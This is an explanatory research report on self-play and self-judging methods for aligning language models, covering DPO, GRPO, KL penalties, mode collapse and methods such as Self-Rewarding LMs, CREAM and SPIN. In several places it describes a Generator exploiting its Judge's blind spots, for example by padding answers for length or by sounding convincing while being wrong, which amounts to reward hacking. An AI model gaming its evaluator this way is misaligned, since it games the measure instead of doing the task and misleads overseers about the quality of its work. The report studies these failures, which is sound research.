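# Self-play and self-judging in language model alignment: role rotation, judge exploitation and mode collapse

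## How a model can be trained on its own judgments

Self-play and self-judging are ways of training a language model with little or no human feedback. In self-judging, the model evaluates its own outputs, and those evaluations become its reward. In self-play, the model competes or cooperates with itself, a copy of itself or an earlier version. Developers use both in alignment, the stage after pretraining in which a model that can only continue text learns to give the answers people want. In this report, the Generator writes the answers used for training, and the Judge scores or ranks answers. One model can fill both roles, or two models can fill one each.

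These schemes tend to fail in two ways. One role may learn to exploit the other, as when a Generator finds phrasings that earn high scores for wrong answers, or the outputs may shrink to a narrow set even though many different answers would be acceptable. Some researchers have tried to prevent both failures through role rotation, which swaps the roles between models during training. It is hard to assess whether this helps without knowing how the training works.

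### Why use a model as the judge

In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. A language model can make the comparisons instead, and Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) named this reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). It is much cheaper. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) put the cost of one comparison at $0.67 for a human and $0.06 for a language model. The gap has since widened. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), with prices for 2026, gives $1 to more than $10 for a human preference and less than a cent for an AI one. But with RLAIF the model learns from a substitute for human preference, and any bias in the substitute goes into the training.

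The hope that a model could go further and improve without outside help comes from board games. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at Go by playing against itself, and *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) names it as the inspiration for self-play in language models. But in Go the rules decide who won. Even when two copies of a weak player play badly, the final count is correct, so the winner's moves were better than the loser's, at least on average. *Search Self-play* (2025) includes this condition in its definition of self-play, in which the model plays several roles and learns from outcomes that game rules compute.

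Tests can check a program and arithmetic can check a sum, but most requests to a language model have no such check. Nothing settles, for example, which of two condolence letters is better. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field and found that most self-play work is in domains where a machine can check the answer. It also tested models as judges on 150 examples in which length, formatting or a confident tone could mislead them about quality. GPT-5.1 chose correctly 54% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2 36%, below the 50% expected from guessing. With a written rubric, both reached 75%. Models can therefore judge, and instructions help a good deal, but a quarter of those verdicts were still wrong, and a Generator gets thousands of attempts during training to find such errors.

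### One training round

Each round has three steps. The Generator samples several answers to a prompt, the Judge evaluates them, and an algorithm adjusts the Generator to make the better answers more probable. The next round begins with the adjusted model. The main algorithms differ in the third step.

The simplest method uses preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt and a verdict on which is better. The Bradley-Terry model, the usual mathematical model of such verdicts, gives every answer a hidden score. The chance that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores, which the logistic function σ converts into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%.

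Earlier pipelines fitted a separate reward model to the verdicts and then trained the language model against it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can skip the reward model (the method goes by DPO). Write p for the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and q for the probability under the reference model, normally the model as it stood at the start. With w for the preferred answer and l for the rejected one, DPO minimises

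m = ln(p(w)/q(w)) − ln(p(l)/q(l))

loss = −ln σ(β × m)

The margin m measures how much training has raised the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and β is a constant that sets how strongly the reference model constrains the trained one. At the start p equals q, so m is 0 and the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If the model doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, m rises to 1.39, and with β at 0.1 the loss falls to 0.63. The update is largest for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Because the loss depends only on the margin, it also falls when both answers become less likely, provided the rejected one drops faster.

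Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses scores instead of pairs. A second network, the value model, predicts the expected score, and the difference between the actual and the expected score is the advantage. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. PPO also clips each update, so a token gets no further push from a batch once its probability has moved by more than a set fraction in the favoured direction. PPO needs a lot of memory because the full pipeline keeps four models loaded at once: the one in training, the reference, the reward model and the value model (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*).

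*DeepSeekMath* (2024) removed the value model. Its algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same question, 64 in the original work, and takes the group's average score as the expected one. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Four answers are enough to see how this behaves:

| Judge's scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
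|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 6, 5, 5 | 6 | 1.22 | +1.63, 0, −0.82, −0.82 |
| 7.1, 7, 7, 7 | 7.025 | 0.043 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

In the top row, the best answer gains, the average one doesn't change and the two weak ones lose. In the middle row, the Judge gives the answers nearly equal scores, but dividing by a tiny standard deviation turns a difference of 0.1 into an update as large as the one in the top row. The model therefore learns from noise whenever such a small difference is only noise. Wang and colleagues report that the developers of the open model OLMo 3 dropped the division to avoid this amplification.

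In the bottom row, every advantage is zero, so the reward contributes nothing to the update, as a short proof in *ExTra* (2026) confirms. This happens often. If each answer passes with probability s, a group of g answers is all right or all wrong with probability s^g + (1 − s)^g. For four answers, that is 12.5% when s is 0.5 and 66% when s is 0.9. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports identical rewards in 9,922 of 16,882 steps (59%) of an ordinary GRPO run on mathematics problems with eight answers per group. The share rose from 54% early in the run to 62% late. Some developers now discard such groups and sample others in their place.

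In that run the rewards came from an answer key. Learning can also stop when a model acts as Judge. If the Judge accepts everything, every answer gets the same score and learning stops, whether or not any answer is correct.

### The KL penalty

Nothing described so far stops the model from drifting into strange behaviour. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) explains that if a model maximises only reward, and one answer has the top score, the best policy is to give that answer every time. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model. This penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln(p/q) over the trained model's answers, where p is the probability of an answer under the trained model and q is its probability under the reference model. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the trained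 model favours answers that were unlikely under the reference model. Training then maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. PPO, as used in RLHF, subtracts the penalty from the reward at each token, GRPO adds it to the loss as a separate term, and DPO's formula already includes it.

The iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* resets the reference model to the current model at the start of each iteration. The KL penalty therefore limits drift within each iteration but not the total drift, which matters for any scheme that runs over many rounds.

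Researchers disagree about whether the KL penalty keeps a model's outputs diverse. Rafailov and colleagues wrote that it does, and that it also keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) offers a proof that, with the penalty, the best policy gives a nonzero probability to every answer the reference model could give. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use the same formula to argue nearly the opposite. At the optimum, an answer's probability is proportional to q × exp(reward/β), where q is its probability under the reference model and β is the weight of the penalty. If the reference model gives two answers equal probability and their rewards differ by 0.1, the better one becomes more than 10^43 times as probable at β = 0.001,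 a commonly used value, and about 12 times as probable at β = 0.04.

Both results are correct. The proof rules out only a probability of exactly zero, and an answer with a probability of one in 10^43 will never be sampled. GX-Chen and colleagues' result is therefore the more useful one in practice, at least where the penalty is weak. They also describe an imbalance that no choice of β can fix. When two answers earn the same reward, training preserves the ratio of their probabilities, so if the reference model gave one correct solution 15 times as often as another, the optimal model does too. Their fix is to change the reward by adding a bonus for good answers that are unlikely under the reference model.

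A strong penalty does help preserve diversity. The theoretical analysis in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that diversity keeps falling without the penalty. It also found that the penalty preserves some diversity when the starting model is already capable, but lowers accuracy on the training data. Some recent systems, including OLMo 3, have dropped the penalty.

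### What the players settle into

When two models train against each other, they have no single score to maximise, because what works for one depends on what the other does. The natural end point is a Nash equilibrium, where neither model can do better by changing only its own strategy.

Suppose two models each answer a prompt and a Judge picks the winner, preferring thorough answers to brief ones, brief ones to friendly ones, and friendly ones to thorough ones. Bradley–Terry scores can't describe this Judge, because scores put the styles in a single order and these preferences form a cycle. If a model always uses the same style, its opponent can win by using the style the Judge prefers to it. At equilibrium, each model uses each style a third of the time, since no opponent can then win more than half its games. This mixed policy is a von Neumann winner, meaning that it wins at least half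 the time against every other policy, and several self-play methods aim for one.

The equilibrium in this example is diverse only because the preferences form a cycle. If one answer beats all the others, the equilibrium is to give that answer every time. The Judge decides which answer wins, so if it prefers confident nonsense to all other answers, the equilibrium is confident nonsense. An algorithm that is proven to converge to the equilibrium will then learn to produce it.

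### Four things that go by the name of collapse

Papers in this area use "collapse" for at least four different events, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Mode collapse is the narrowing of outputs to a few kinds, although many would be acceptable. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured it in the Olmo 3 models by sampling 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks. The effective number of distinct meanings among the 16 fell from about 3.4 before post-training to 1.8 after it, and to 1.3 on grade-school mathematics. In story writing, a rise in the variety of phrases (from 0.23 to 0.80 on their scale) hid a fall in the distance in meaning between stories (from 0.54 to 0.20). The stories were also better, beating the base model's more than 97% of the time. A test that grades one answer at a time will therefore miss mode collapse.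 *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) makes the same point more generally, noting that reward rises, KL divergence stabilizes and each output looks fine.

Two of their findings affect how much of the lost diversity can be attributed to self-judging. First, the reasoning version of the model lost 62% of its diversity during supervised training on the outputs of just two teacher models, before any reward was used. Its later reinforcement learning stage, which had no KL penalty, restored about 4 points, though little diversity was left to lose by then. Second, some of the lost diversity was harmless because it consisted of wrong answers. On one set of programming problems, only 38% of the drop came from reduced variety among correct solutions.

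Drift is distance from the starting model, and KL divergence is its usual measure. It is easy to take drift for mode collapse, since the same penalty is meant to restrain both, but they come apart. Imagine a model that suggests names for a cat. It chooses among four common names 99% of the time and four rare ones 1% of the time. Training could change it in either of these ways:

| | Each common name | Each rare name | KL from the start | Effective number of names |
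|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 24.75% | 0.25% | 0 | 4.2 |
| Model A | 0.25% | 24.75% | 4.50 | 4.2 |
| Model B | 100% for one, 0% for the rest | 0% | 1.40 | 1 |

Model A has drifted far from the original model, but its outputs are exactly as diverse as before. Model B outputs the same name every time, yet its KL penalty is less than a third of Model A's, because the penalty is small when a model collapses onto an output it already gave high probability.

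The third event is degradation from training on one's own data, usually called "model collapse". Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, found eight definitions of the term in 28 papers. In a textbook case, one fits a bell curve to data, draws new data from the curve, fits again and repeats. The spread shrinks, but the error grows because the centre drifts, so even here drift and loss of diversity are separate processes. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the catastrophic predictions mostly assume that each generation deletes all earlier data and learns only from its predecessor's output, which they consider unrealistic for pretraining. That is less reassuring for self-judging, where a model may well train only on its own recent answers. However, a Judge selects among those answers, and the bell-curve example has no selection.

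Last, accuracy can simply fall as training goes on. Yu and colleagues report a mild case, in which a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model trained with one self-training method rose from 45.3 to 50.6 on a set of benchmarks by the third iteration. Further rounds brought marginal gains or losses. This can happen with or without any narrowing, and you can detect it only with an answer key from outside the training loop.

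### Who holds which role

There are four basic arrangements, and they differ in what the Generator is up against.

One model can act as both Generator and Judge, with only the prompt determining whether it writes or grades answers. Self-Rewarding Language Models, which learn from scores they give their own answers, are the best-known case. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) studies a similar loop in which Qwen3 models answer mathematics questions and judge the results. The researchers keep an answer key that neither role sees. If both roles share all their weights, every update to the Generator also changes the Judge.

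A model can also play against an earlier version of itself, trying to beat that version's answers. These answers get harder to beat as the model improves. Training still needs an outside standard for which answer is better, which may be a set of human-written answers or a separate preference model.

Other methods use separate models in fixed roles, and differ mainly in whether the Judge learns. *SCOPE* (2026) trains one model to set tasks and another to solve them, and keeps the Judge frozen as a copy of the original base model. *J-Zero* (2026) has the same three roles but also updates the Judge, on the grounds that a fixed one may limit improvement. A frozen Judge provides an outside signal that the training loop can't corrupt, but the Generator has the whole run to find its blind spots. Training the Judge can correct those blind spots, but can also let it drift along with the Generator.

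Finally, two models can swap the roles of writer and judge during training. This is meant to keep each model from spending the entire run learning one fixed partner's weaknesses, and to keep it from forgetting what a good answer is, since it will have to judge again. The idea is attractive but hard to test, because swapping also gives both models practice at both roles. A fair comparison would need a run in which each model learns to write and to judge but never swaps roles with the other.

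## One model that writes and grades its own answers

The simplest form of self-judging uses one model to both write and grade answers. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) set out the standard method in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, and most later versions modify it. They criticized ordinary RLHF for keeping the reward model frozen, which prevents it from improving along with the Generator. If the Generator and Judge share weights, training that makes the model better at following instructions may also make it better at grading, because grading an answer is itself an instruction-following task.

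### The recipe

The loop starts from human data. Yuan and colleagues took 3,200 good question-and-answer examples from Open Assistant, a public collection of human-written conversations, and trained Llama 2 70B on them. They added 1,630 examples of grading. Open Assistant has human rankings of several replies to the same prompt but no written evaluations, so the researchers had a model write the evaluations and kept those that agreed with the human rankings. Training on both sets produced the first model, M1. Each later round had five steps:

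1. A language model writes new prompts after seeing eight examples. In the main experiments this was a separate model that never changed.
2. The current model samples four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model grades each answer out of 5. It does this three times, and the average is the answer's score.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a preference pair, unless their scores are equal.
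5. DPO trains the model on the pairs, and the next round begins with the result.

The grading prompt adds up points to give a score out of five. An answer earns one point for relevance, another for addressing a substantial part of the question, a third for answering its basic elements usefully, a fourth for being clear, well organised and written as an AI assistant would write it, and a fifth for expert quality with nothing superfluous. Before any training on grading, the model ranked pairs of replies in the same order as humans 65.1% of the time with this prompt, compared with 26.6% with a prompt that had the model choose one of five described quality levels.

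The grading examples also mattered. Without them, the model often ignored the scoring format, and when it followed the format it gave nearly everything a 4. Most pairs were ties, so the first round of DPO had 541 pairs to learn from instead of 3,964. The model needed rejected answers too. It did not improve when Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned it on 11,254 answers that had earned full marks, without any rejected ones.

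### What the first experiment found

The experiment ran for three iterations, but the first was the supervised training on human data, so the model learned from its own grades only twice.

| | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Agreement with human rankings, by pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length (AlpacaEval) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
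| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 60.27% | 59.29% | 57.70% |

AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 prompts, and GPT-4 judges whether the tested model's answer or GPT-4 Turbo's is better. M3 won 20.44% of these comparisons, more than Claude 2 (17.19%) and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 (15.76%). When GPT-4 compared the M models directly, M2 beat M1 on 55.5% of prompts and lost on 11.7%, and M3 beat M2 on 47.7% and lost on 12.5%. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model wrote each one, and found the same trend. Performance on mathematics and reasoning improved little or not at all, and Yuan and colleagues concluded that the method mainly helps a model make better use of its existing knowledge.

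The rise in judging ability was the most novel result because the two rounds of DPO contained no new grading examples. But self-rewarding added only 3 points of agreement, after the human-derived grading examples had already raised it from 65.1% to 78.7%. The test replies were also written by people, and a model can get better at ranking those without getting better at ranking its own answers, the skill the loop depends on.

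Answer length is a bigger problem. M3's answers were 2.3 times as long as M1's, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledged that length may explain part of the gain, because judges tend to rate longer answers more highly. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran the same kind of loop on Mistral-7B-Instruct and also reported AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, which corrects for this bias:

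| | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 16.14% | 23.52% | 1,549 |
| Round 1 | 26.09% | 26.74% | 1,916 |
| Round 2 | 27.20% | 24.82% | 2,446 |
| Round 3 | 28.44% | 24.01% | 2,871 |

The model improved on both measures in the first round. After that, its win rate rose only because it wrote longer answers, and by the third round it had lost most of the real gain. Not every model behaves like this (a Llama 3.1 8B model discussed below improved on both measures for four rounds), but we can't tell the two cases apart from a raw win rate.

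Yuan and colleagues called their results preliminary, wrote that the improvement "likely saturates in realistic scenarios", and left open whether reward hacking could occur in their loop. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* later took up that question by measuring how self-play corrupts such a Judge. In Yuan and colleagues' loop, Claude 2 compared the model's latest answers with its earlier ones every 200 training steps, and the researchers used the verdicts to decide when to stop. This outside signal gave some protection against overtraining that a fully closed loop would lack.

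### Why the gains run out

Two rounds were too few to show saturation, but *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ran four on Llama 3.1 8B and found that the chosen and rejected answers became increasingly alike. GPT-4o-mini graded both throughout, and the gap between their scores shrank to a ninth of its original size. As the model improves, its worst answer to a prompt improves too, so the model learns less from comparing that answer with its best one.

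The DPO gradient shows why this slows training. The loss is −ln σ(β × m), where m is the margin between the chosen answer w and the rejected answer l. The slope of ln σ(z) is 1 − σ(z), and the reference model's probabilities are constants, so they drop out. This leaves

gradient of the loss = −β × (1 − σ(β × m)) × (∇ln p(w) − ∇ln p(l))

Here ∇ln p(w) is the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of w fastest. The factor 1 − σ(β × m) scales the step. It is 0.5 at the start of each round, when m is 0, and falls as the model learns the pair. The last factor sets the direction. If w and l were the same answer, its two terms would cancel and the model would learn nothing from the pair.

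The paper extends this to answers that are merely similar. Let h(w) and h(l) be the vectors with which the model represents the two answers internally. If ∇ln p changes smoothly as h changes, then its values at the two points can differ by at most its fastest rate of change between them, C, times the distance:

‖∇ln p(w) − ∇ln p(l)‖ ≤ C × ‖h(w) − h(l)‖

As the representations converge, the right-hand side goes to zero, and so does the gradient.

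This argument describes a tendency well, but it is weak as a proof about language models because it treats answers as points in a continuous space, while real answers are strings of separate tokens. Two paraphrases can have nearly the same representation but few words in common, and DPO will still make the words of one more likely and those of the other less likely. In the experiment, learning slowed but didn't stop. The AlpacaEval win rate rose in every round, from 11.0% after the first to 19.7% after the fourth, while scores on two other benchmarks peaked in the third.

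### Borrowing answers from the past and the future

*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* proposes a remedy that uses answers from two models. In each round, the current model and the original one (saved after supervised training) each write seven answers to every prompt, and the current model grades all fourteen. The chosen answer is the current model's best, and the rejected answer is the worst of the fourteen. As training goes on, the rejected answer increasingly comes from the original model, which never improves.

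DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model. It writes seven more answers, and if the best of them outscores the chosen answer, it takes that answer's place. The current model then trains on the revised pairs, and the researchers discard the future model. Because each round trains two models, they compared two rounds of their method with four of plain self-rewarding. These are the AlpacaEval 2.0 results after the final round:

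| Model | Win rate, plain | Win rate, temporal | Length-controlled, plain | Length-controlled, temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.42% | 8.20% | 3.37% | 3.41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.69% | 29.44% | 19.92% | 27.94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.91% | 33.66% | 35.57% | 38.70% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.14% | 35.90% | 21.53% | 34.01% |
| Mistral 7B | 27.58% | 35.16% | 25.48% | 30.58% |

The method helped the three mid-sized models a great deal. It helped the 70B model much less, and the 3B model's gain disappeared once length was controlled. Nearly all the benefit came from using old rejected answers. With these but no future model, Llama 3.1 8B reached 29.06% after four rounds, compared with 29.44% for the full method, although the future model added about 2 points on the length-controlled measure.

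Another experiment replaced the self-judge with AutoJ-13B, a separate model built for grading. Plain self-rewarding then reached a win rate of 28.94%, almost as high as the temporal method with its own Judge. But its length-controlled rate was 19.59%, no better than with the self-judge, so the extra wins probably came from longer answers. A different Judge has its own biases, which a Generator can also learn.

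The paper acknowledges that the method cannot help if plain self-rewarding brings no improvement at all, because there is then nothing to amplify. The method also doesn't improve the Judge's ability. It gives the Judge easier comparisons, since a recent good answer and an old bad one are hard to confuse. This may explain part of the method's success, and it points to a second reason why the loop fails.

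### When the labels turn into noise

A vanishing gradient would leave a model where it was, but some models get worse. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, trained a small Llama 3 model on its own preferences for five rounds and tested it on science questions, commonsense reasoning and grade-school mathematics. Its average accuracy was 80.24% after supervised training, and then:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
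|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-rewarding | 80.99% | 80.71% | 79.32% | 75.55% | 68.59% |
| CREAM | 81.72% | 83.37% | 83.65% | 83.08% | 82.73% |

The researchers graded the model's answers with its own implicit reward from DPO, ln p − ln q, which measures how much more probable training has made an answer than it was under the original model. This in effect favours whatever training has already pushed the model towards. They did not have the model grade its answers in words because small models do that badly, and in these experiments prompted grading lowered performance from the first round.

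*CREAM* attributes this to the loop having to pick a winner even when two answers are equally good. The choice is then nearly random, but DPO treats it as certain and raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's. Small gradients do little to prevent this, because AdamW, the optimiser in these experiments, divides each update by the recent size of the gradient. The next model then judges answers using whatever arbitrary preference it has learned.

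The verdicts changed from one round to the next, as they should if they are noise. The researchers had successive models rank the same five answers and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 on average for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. For plain self-rewarding, τ was −0.22 between the first two models and −0.08 between the next two. The first pair agreed on both the best and the worst answer 3% of the time and the second pair 12%, compared with 5% expected by chance.

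CREAM uses this instability to limit how strongly the model learns from the Judge's verdicts. It converts τ into an agreement rate C = (τ + 1)/2, averages it over all prompts, and trains on each pair in both directions, with weight C on the Judge's verdict and weight 1 − C on the opposite verdict. Ordinary DPO's loss keeps falling as the model's preference for the chosen answer grows, whereas CREAM's loss is lowest when the model prefers that answer with probability C. At an agreement rate of 0.73, as in the first comparison, that probability is 73%, and at 0.5 the model learns no preference.

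As the table shows, this prevented most of the decline. Adding a penalty against drift to plain self-rewarding helped less, reaching 81.81% in the second round compared with CREAM's 83.37%. But agreement between successive models measures stability, and a stable Judge can repeat the same mistakes. Even with CREAM, the model judged pairs of answers correctly at most 70% of the time.

The Judge's importance is clearest with the weaker Llama 2. Its accuracy fell from 49.35% to 40.08% in two rounds of plain self-rewarding and rose only to 50.51% with CREAM. When a separate reward model with access to the answer key ranked the answers, accuracy reached 59.35%. Evidently, the Generator was producing answers worth learning from that the self-judge failed to pick out. Some researchers therefore train the model's judging too, as in Meta-Rewarding and *J-Zero*, whose models were still improving at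 the tenth iteration.

### Two Judges in one model

One can rank answers with a DPO-trained model by prompting it to grade them, as in the original recipe, or by computing its implicit reward, as in *CREAM*. If the model applied a single coherent standard, the two rankings should mostly agree. Zhou and colleagues compared them over three rounds of self-rewarding with Mistral-7B and found that they disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs, about as often as they would by chance.

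DPO fits the implicit reward to the labels that the prompted Judge produced one round earlier, so when the two disagree about those same pairs, the prompted Judge is mostly contradicting its own earlier verdicts. Its accuracy on RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs with known labels, suggests that it is not improving and correcting earlier mistakes. The prompted Judge was right about 50% of the time for Mistral-7B, which is no better than chance, and 60% for the stronger Mistral-7B-Instruct. Yuan and colleagues' 70B Judge agreed with people on about 80% of pairs. Although that test was different, the contrast suggests that the original recipe needs a capable model to begin with.

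To fix this, Zhou and colleagues train the two Judges to agree. Each Judge estimates the probability that the first answer is better. When one is more than 70% sure, an extra loss pulls the other towards its verdict. Another term rewards confidence, because the Judges could otherwise agree perfectly by always giving 50%. DPO then uses only the pairs on which the Judges currently agree, and the model relabels these at every training step. To reduce the prompted Judge's biases, the researchers average its verdicts over two grading prompts and both orders of the answers, and subtract a penalty for length.

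On Mistral-7B, the length-controlled win rate rose from 10.81% to 24.92% in three rounds. Plain self-rewarding rose from 10.65% to 12.58% and then fell to 10.74%. Training with a strong outside reward model, Skywork-Reward-8B, reached 15.91%. The win rate of Mistral-7B-Instruct rose from 22.06% to 35.02%. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed.

It is less clear that enforced agreement caused the improvement. When the researchers repeated the last round without the agreement loss, the model still reached 22.69%, and without the filter on pairs it reached 22.43%. These runs all started from a model already trained for two rounds with the full method, so they can't show what each part contributed over the whole run. Agreement did indicate accuracy on RewardBench, where verdicts that both Judges shared were more accurate than those of either Judge alone. But both Judges are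 the same network trained on the same answers, so an error they share will pass the filter, and the agreement loss may even spread errors from one to the other.

### A guarantee for a different reward

All this evidence comes from experiments. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer a theory, which they describe as the first rigorous guarantee for iterated self-rewarding. To make the mathematics tractable, they define the reward for an answer as its log-probability under the current model, ln p. That makes three different signals that go by the name of self-reward:

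| Signal | How one obtains it | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted grade | The model reads the answer and writes a score | Yuan and colleagues, *Temporal Self-Rewarding* |
| Implicit reward | ln p − ln q, the change since the reference model | *CREAM* |
| Log-probability | ln p, with nothing subtracted | Fu and colleagues |

The choice determines what the theory can say. As before, the best policy under a KL penalty is proportional to q × exp(reward/β). In this theory the reference is the current model and the reward is ln q, so the new probability is proportional to q^(1 + 1/β). Each ideal round simply raises the old probabilities to a power and rescales them. With β = 1 the power is 2, and three possible answers to a question would develop like this:

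| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| After round 1 | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| After round 2 | 86.6% | 11.2% | 2.2% |
| After round 3 | 98.3% | 1.7% | 0.1% |

At β = 0.1, a single round raises the probability of A to 99.6%. The order of the answers never changes. The model becomes reliable if A is correct, but it nearly stops giving the right answer if B is correct. If A, B and C are equally good poems, this is mode collapse, because the model now writes almost nothing but A.

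The main theorem concerns how often the final model remains unsure of its own favourite answer. For n training pairs per round and T rounds, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the share of prompts on which the favourite has a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most

1/(γδ√n) × [1/√c + √κ₀/(1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

Here c is the lowest probability that the model gives its favourite answer on any prompt in any round, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the favourite and the runner-up. The bound depends on the starting model through κ₀, the average over prompts of 1 divided by the probability that model gives its favourite. A starting model that gives its favourite a probability of 1% on every prompt has a κ₀ of 100. No term in the bound measures whether the favourite is correct.

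Fu and colleagues emphasise that the term with κ₀ shrinks exponentially over the rounds, and they take this as the reason self-rewarding can overcome a poor start. But they define c as the lowest confidence on any prompt in any round, including the start, so κ₀ cannot exceed 1/c. This term therefore starts no larger than the other one, and removing it completely can at most halve the bound. The proof also assumes that c and γ stay above zero throughout, and it covers simplified models, not transformers.

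Fu and colleagues defend their reward by citing experiments in which raw log-probability outperformed trained reward models on reasoning tasks. That can happen when a model's most likely answer is usually the right one. But a model prompted to grade four of its own answers may give the highest mark to one it was unlikely to write, and DPO can then make that answer the most likely one. The process in the theorem never does this, so the guarantee does not cover the Judge's ability to overrule the Generator, which is the main reason to have a Judge.

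## Playing against an earlier version of oneself

A model that grades its own answers may prefer the wrong one. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduces SPIN, a method that avoids this problem by not grading answers. SPIN uses the prompts and human-written answers that developers already have from supervised training, and it always treats the human answer as better than the model's.

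Each round has two players, which are successive versions of the same model. The older version, from the previous round, writes an answer to every prompt. The newer version starts as a copy of the older one and learns to tell those answers from human ones. In the next round, the newer version writes the answers, and a copy of it learns to tell them from the human ones. Each version therefore discriminates in one round and generates in the next.

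### One loss for both roles

Learning to recognise human answers also teaches the model to write them, because of the way Chen and colleagues set up the discriminator. Suppose a discriminator gives each answer a score f, which is high if the answer looks human. Under a KL penalty of weight λ, the writer's best response gives each answer a probability p proportional to q × exp(f/λ), where q is its probability under the old model. Solving for f gives λ × ln(p/q), plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. A discriminator of this form already contains the improved writer, so a single network can be both. Its loss is DPO's, with the human answer h as the preferred one, the old model's answer s as the rejected one and λ in place of β:

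loss = −ln σ(λ × m), where m = ln(p(h)/q(h)) − ln(p(s)/q(s))

Training stops when the old model's answers have the same distribution as the human ones. Any pair of answers is then equally likely to appear in either order. If the new model raises one answer relative to the other, it lowers the loss on one order but increases it by more on the reverse, so the average loss is lowest when the model doesn't change. With λ × m at 1, the two losses are 0.31 and 1.31, an average of 0.81, compared with 0.69 for an unchanged model.

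Chen and colleagues also worked out what an ideal round does before that point. If d is an answer's probability in the human data, the new probability is proportional to q × (d/q)^(1/λ). The effect depends heavily on λ. Suppose people choose answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40%, and the model starts at 50% for each. Its probability of choosing A would then be:

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
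|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 5 | 50% | 52.0% | 53.6% | 54.9% |
| λ = 1 | 50% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| λ = 0.1 | 50% | 98.3% | about 0% | about 100% |

Each ideal round multiplies the remaining error, measured in log-odds, by 1 − 1/λ. At λ = 0.1 that factor is −9, so the model overshoots by more each round. Chen and colleagues used 0.1 in their first three rounds and 5 in the last. Their runs didn't oscillate this way, presumably because two passes over the data at a low learning rate stop far short of the exact minimum. The theory therefore shows where SPIN can stop changing, but it doesn't explain why the actual runs moved towards that point.

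### Results by round

The experiments started from a version of Mistral-7B that had already had supervised training on the UltraChat dataset. Chen and colleagues took 50,000 of the same prompts and ran four rounds:

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six benchmarks | 58.14 | 60.80 | 62.12 | 62.97 | 63.16 |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 26.76 | 35.10 | 35.78 | 38.06 | 38.97 |
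| Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 43.73 | 49.18 | 55.17 | 54.91 | 54.90 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 60.92 | 60.03 | 59.34 | 59.93 | 59.99 |

Another pass of ordinary supervised training on UltraChat lowered the average to 57.23, so SPIN's gain did not come simply from repeating the data. SPIN also beat the 61.31 average of a model trained with DPO on about 62,000 preference pairs graded by GPT-4. Updating the opponent mattered too, since extra passes over the first round's answers brought only small gains and never matched the second round, which used new answers.

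The gains shrank to almost nothing by the fourth round, partly because Chen and colleagues had changed the training schedule in ways that made the steps smaller. They cut the learning rate to a fifth after the second round and raised λ fiftyfold for the last. They took the shrinking gains as a sign that the model had reached its limit.

The "human" data in this experiment came from UltraChat, which consists of dialogues generated with OpenAI's Turbo models, so SPIN taught a small model to write more like a stronger one.

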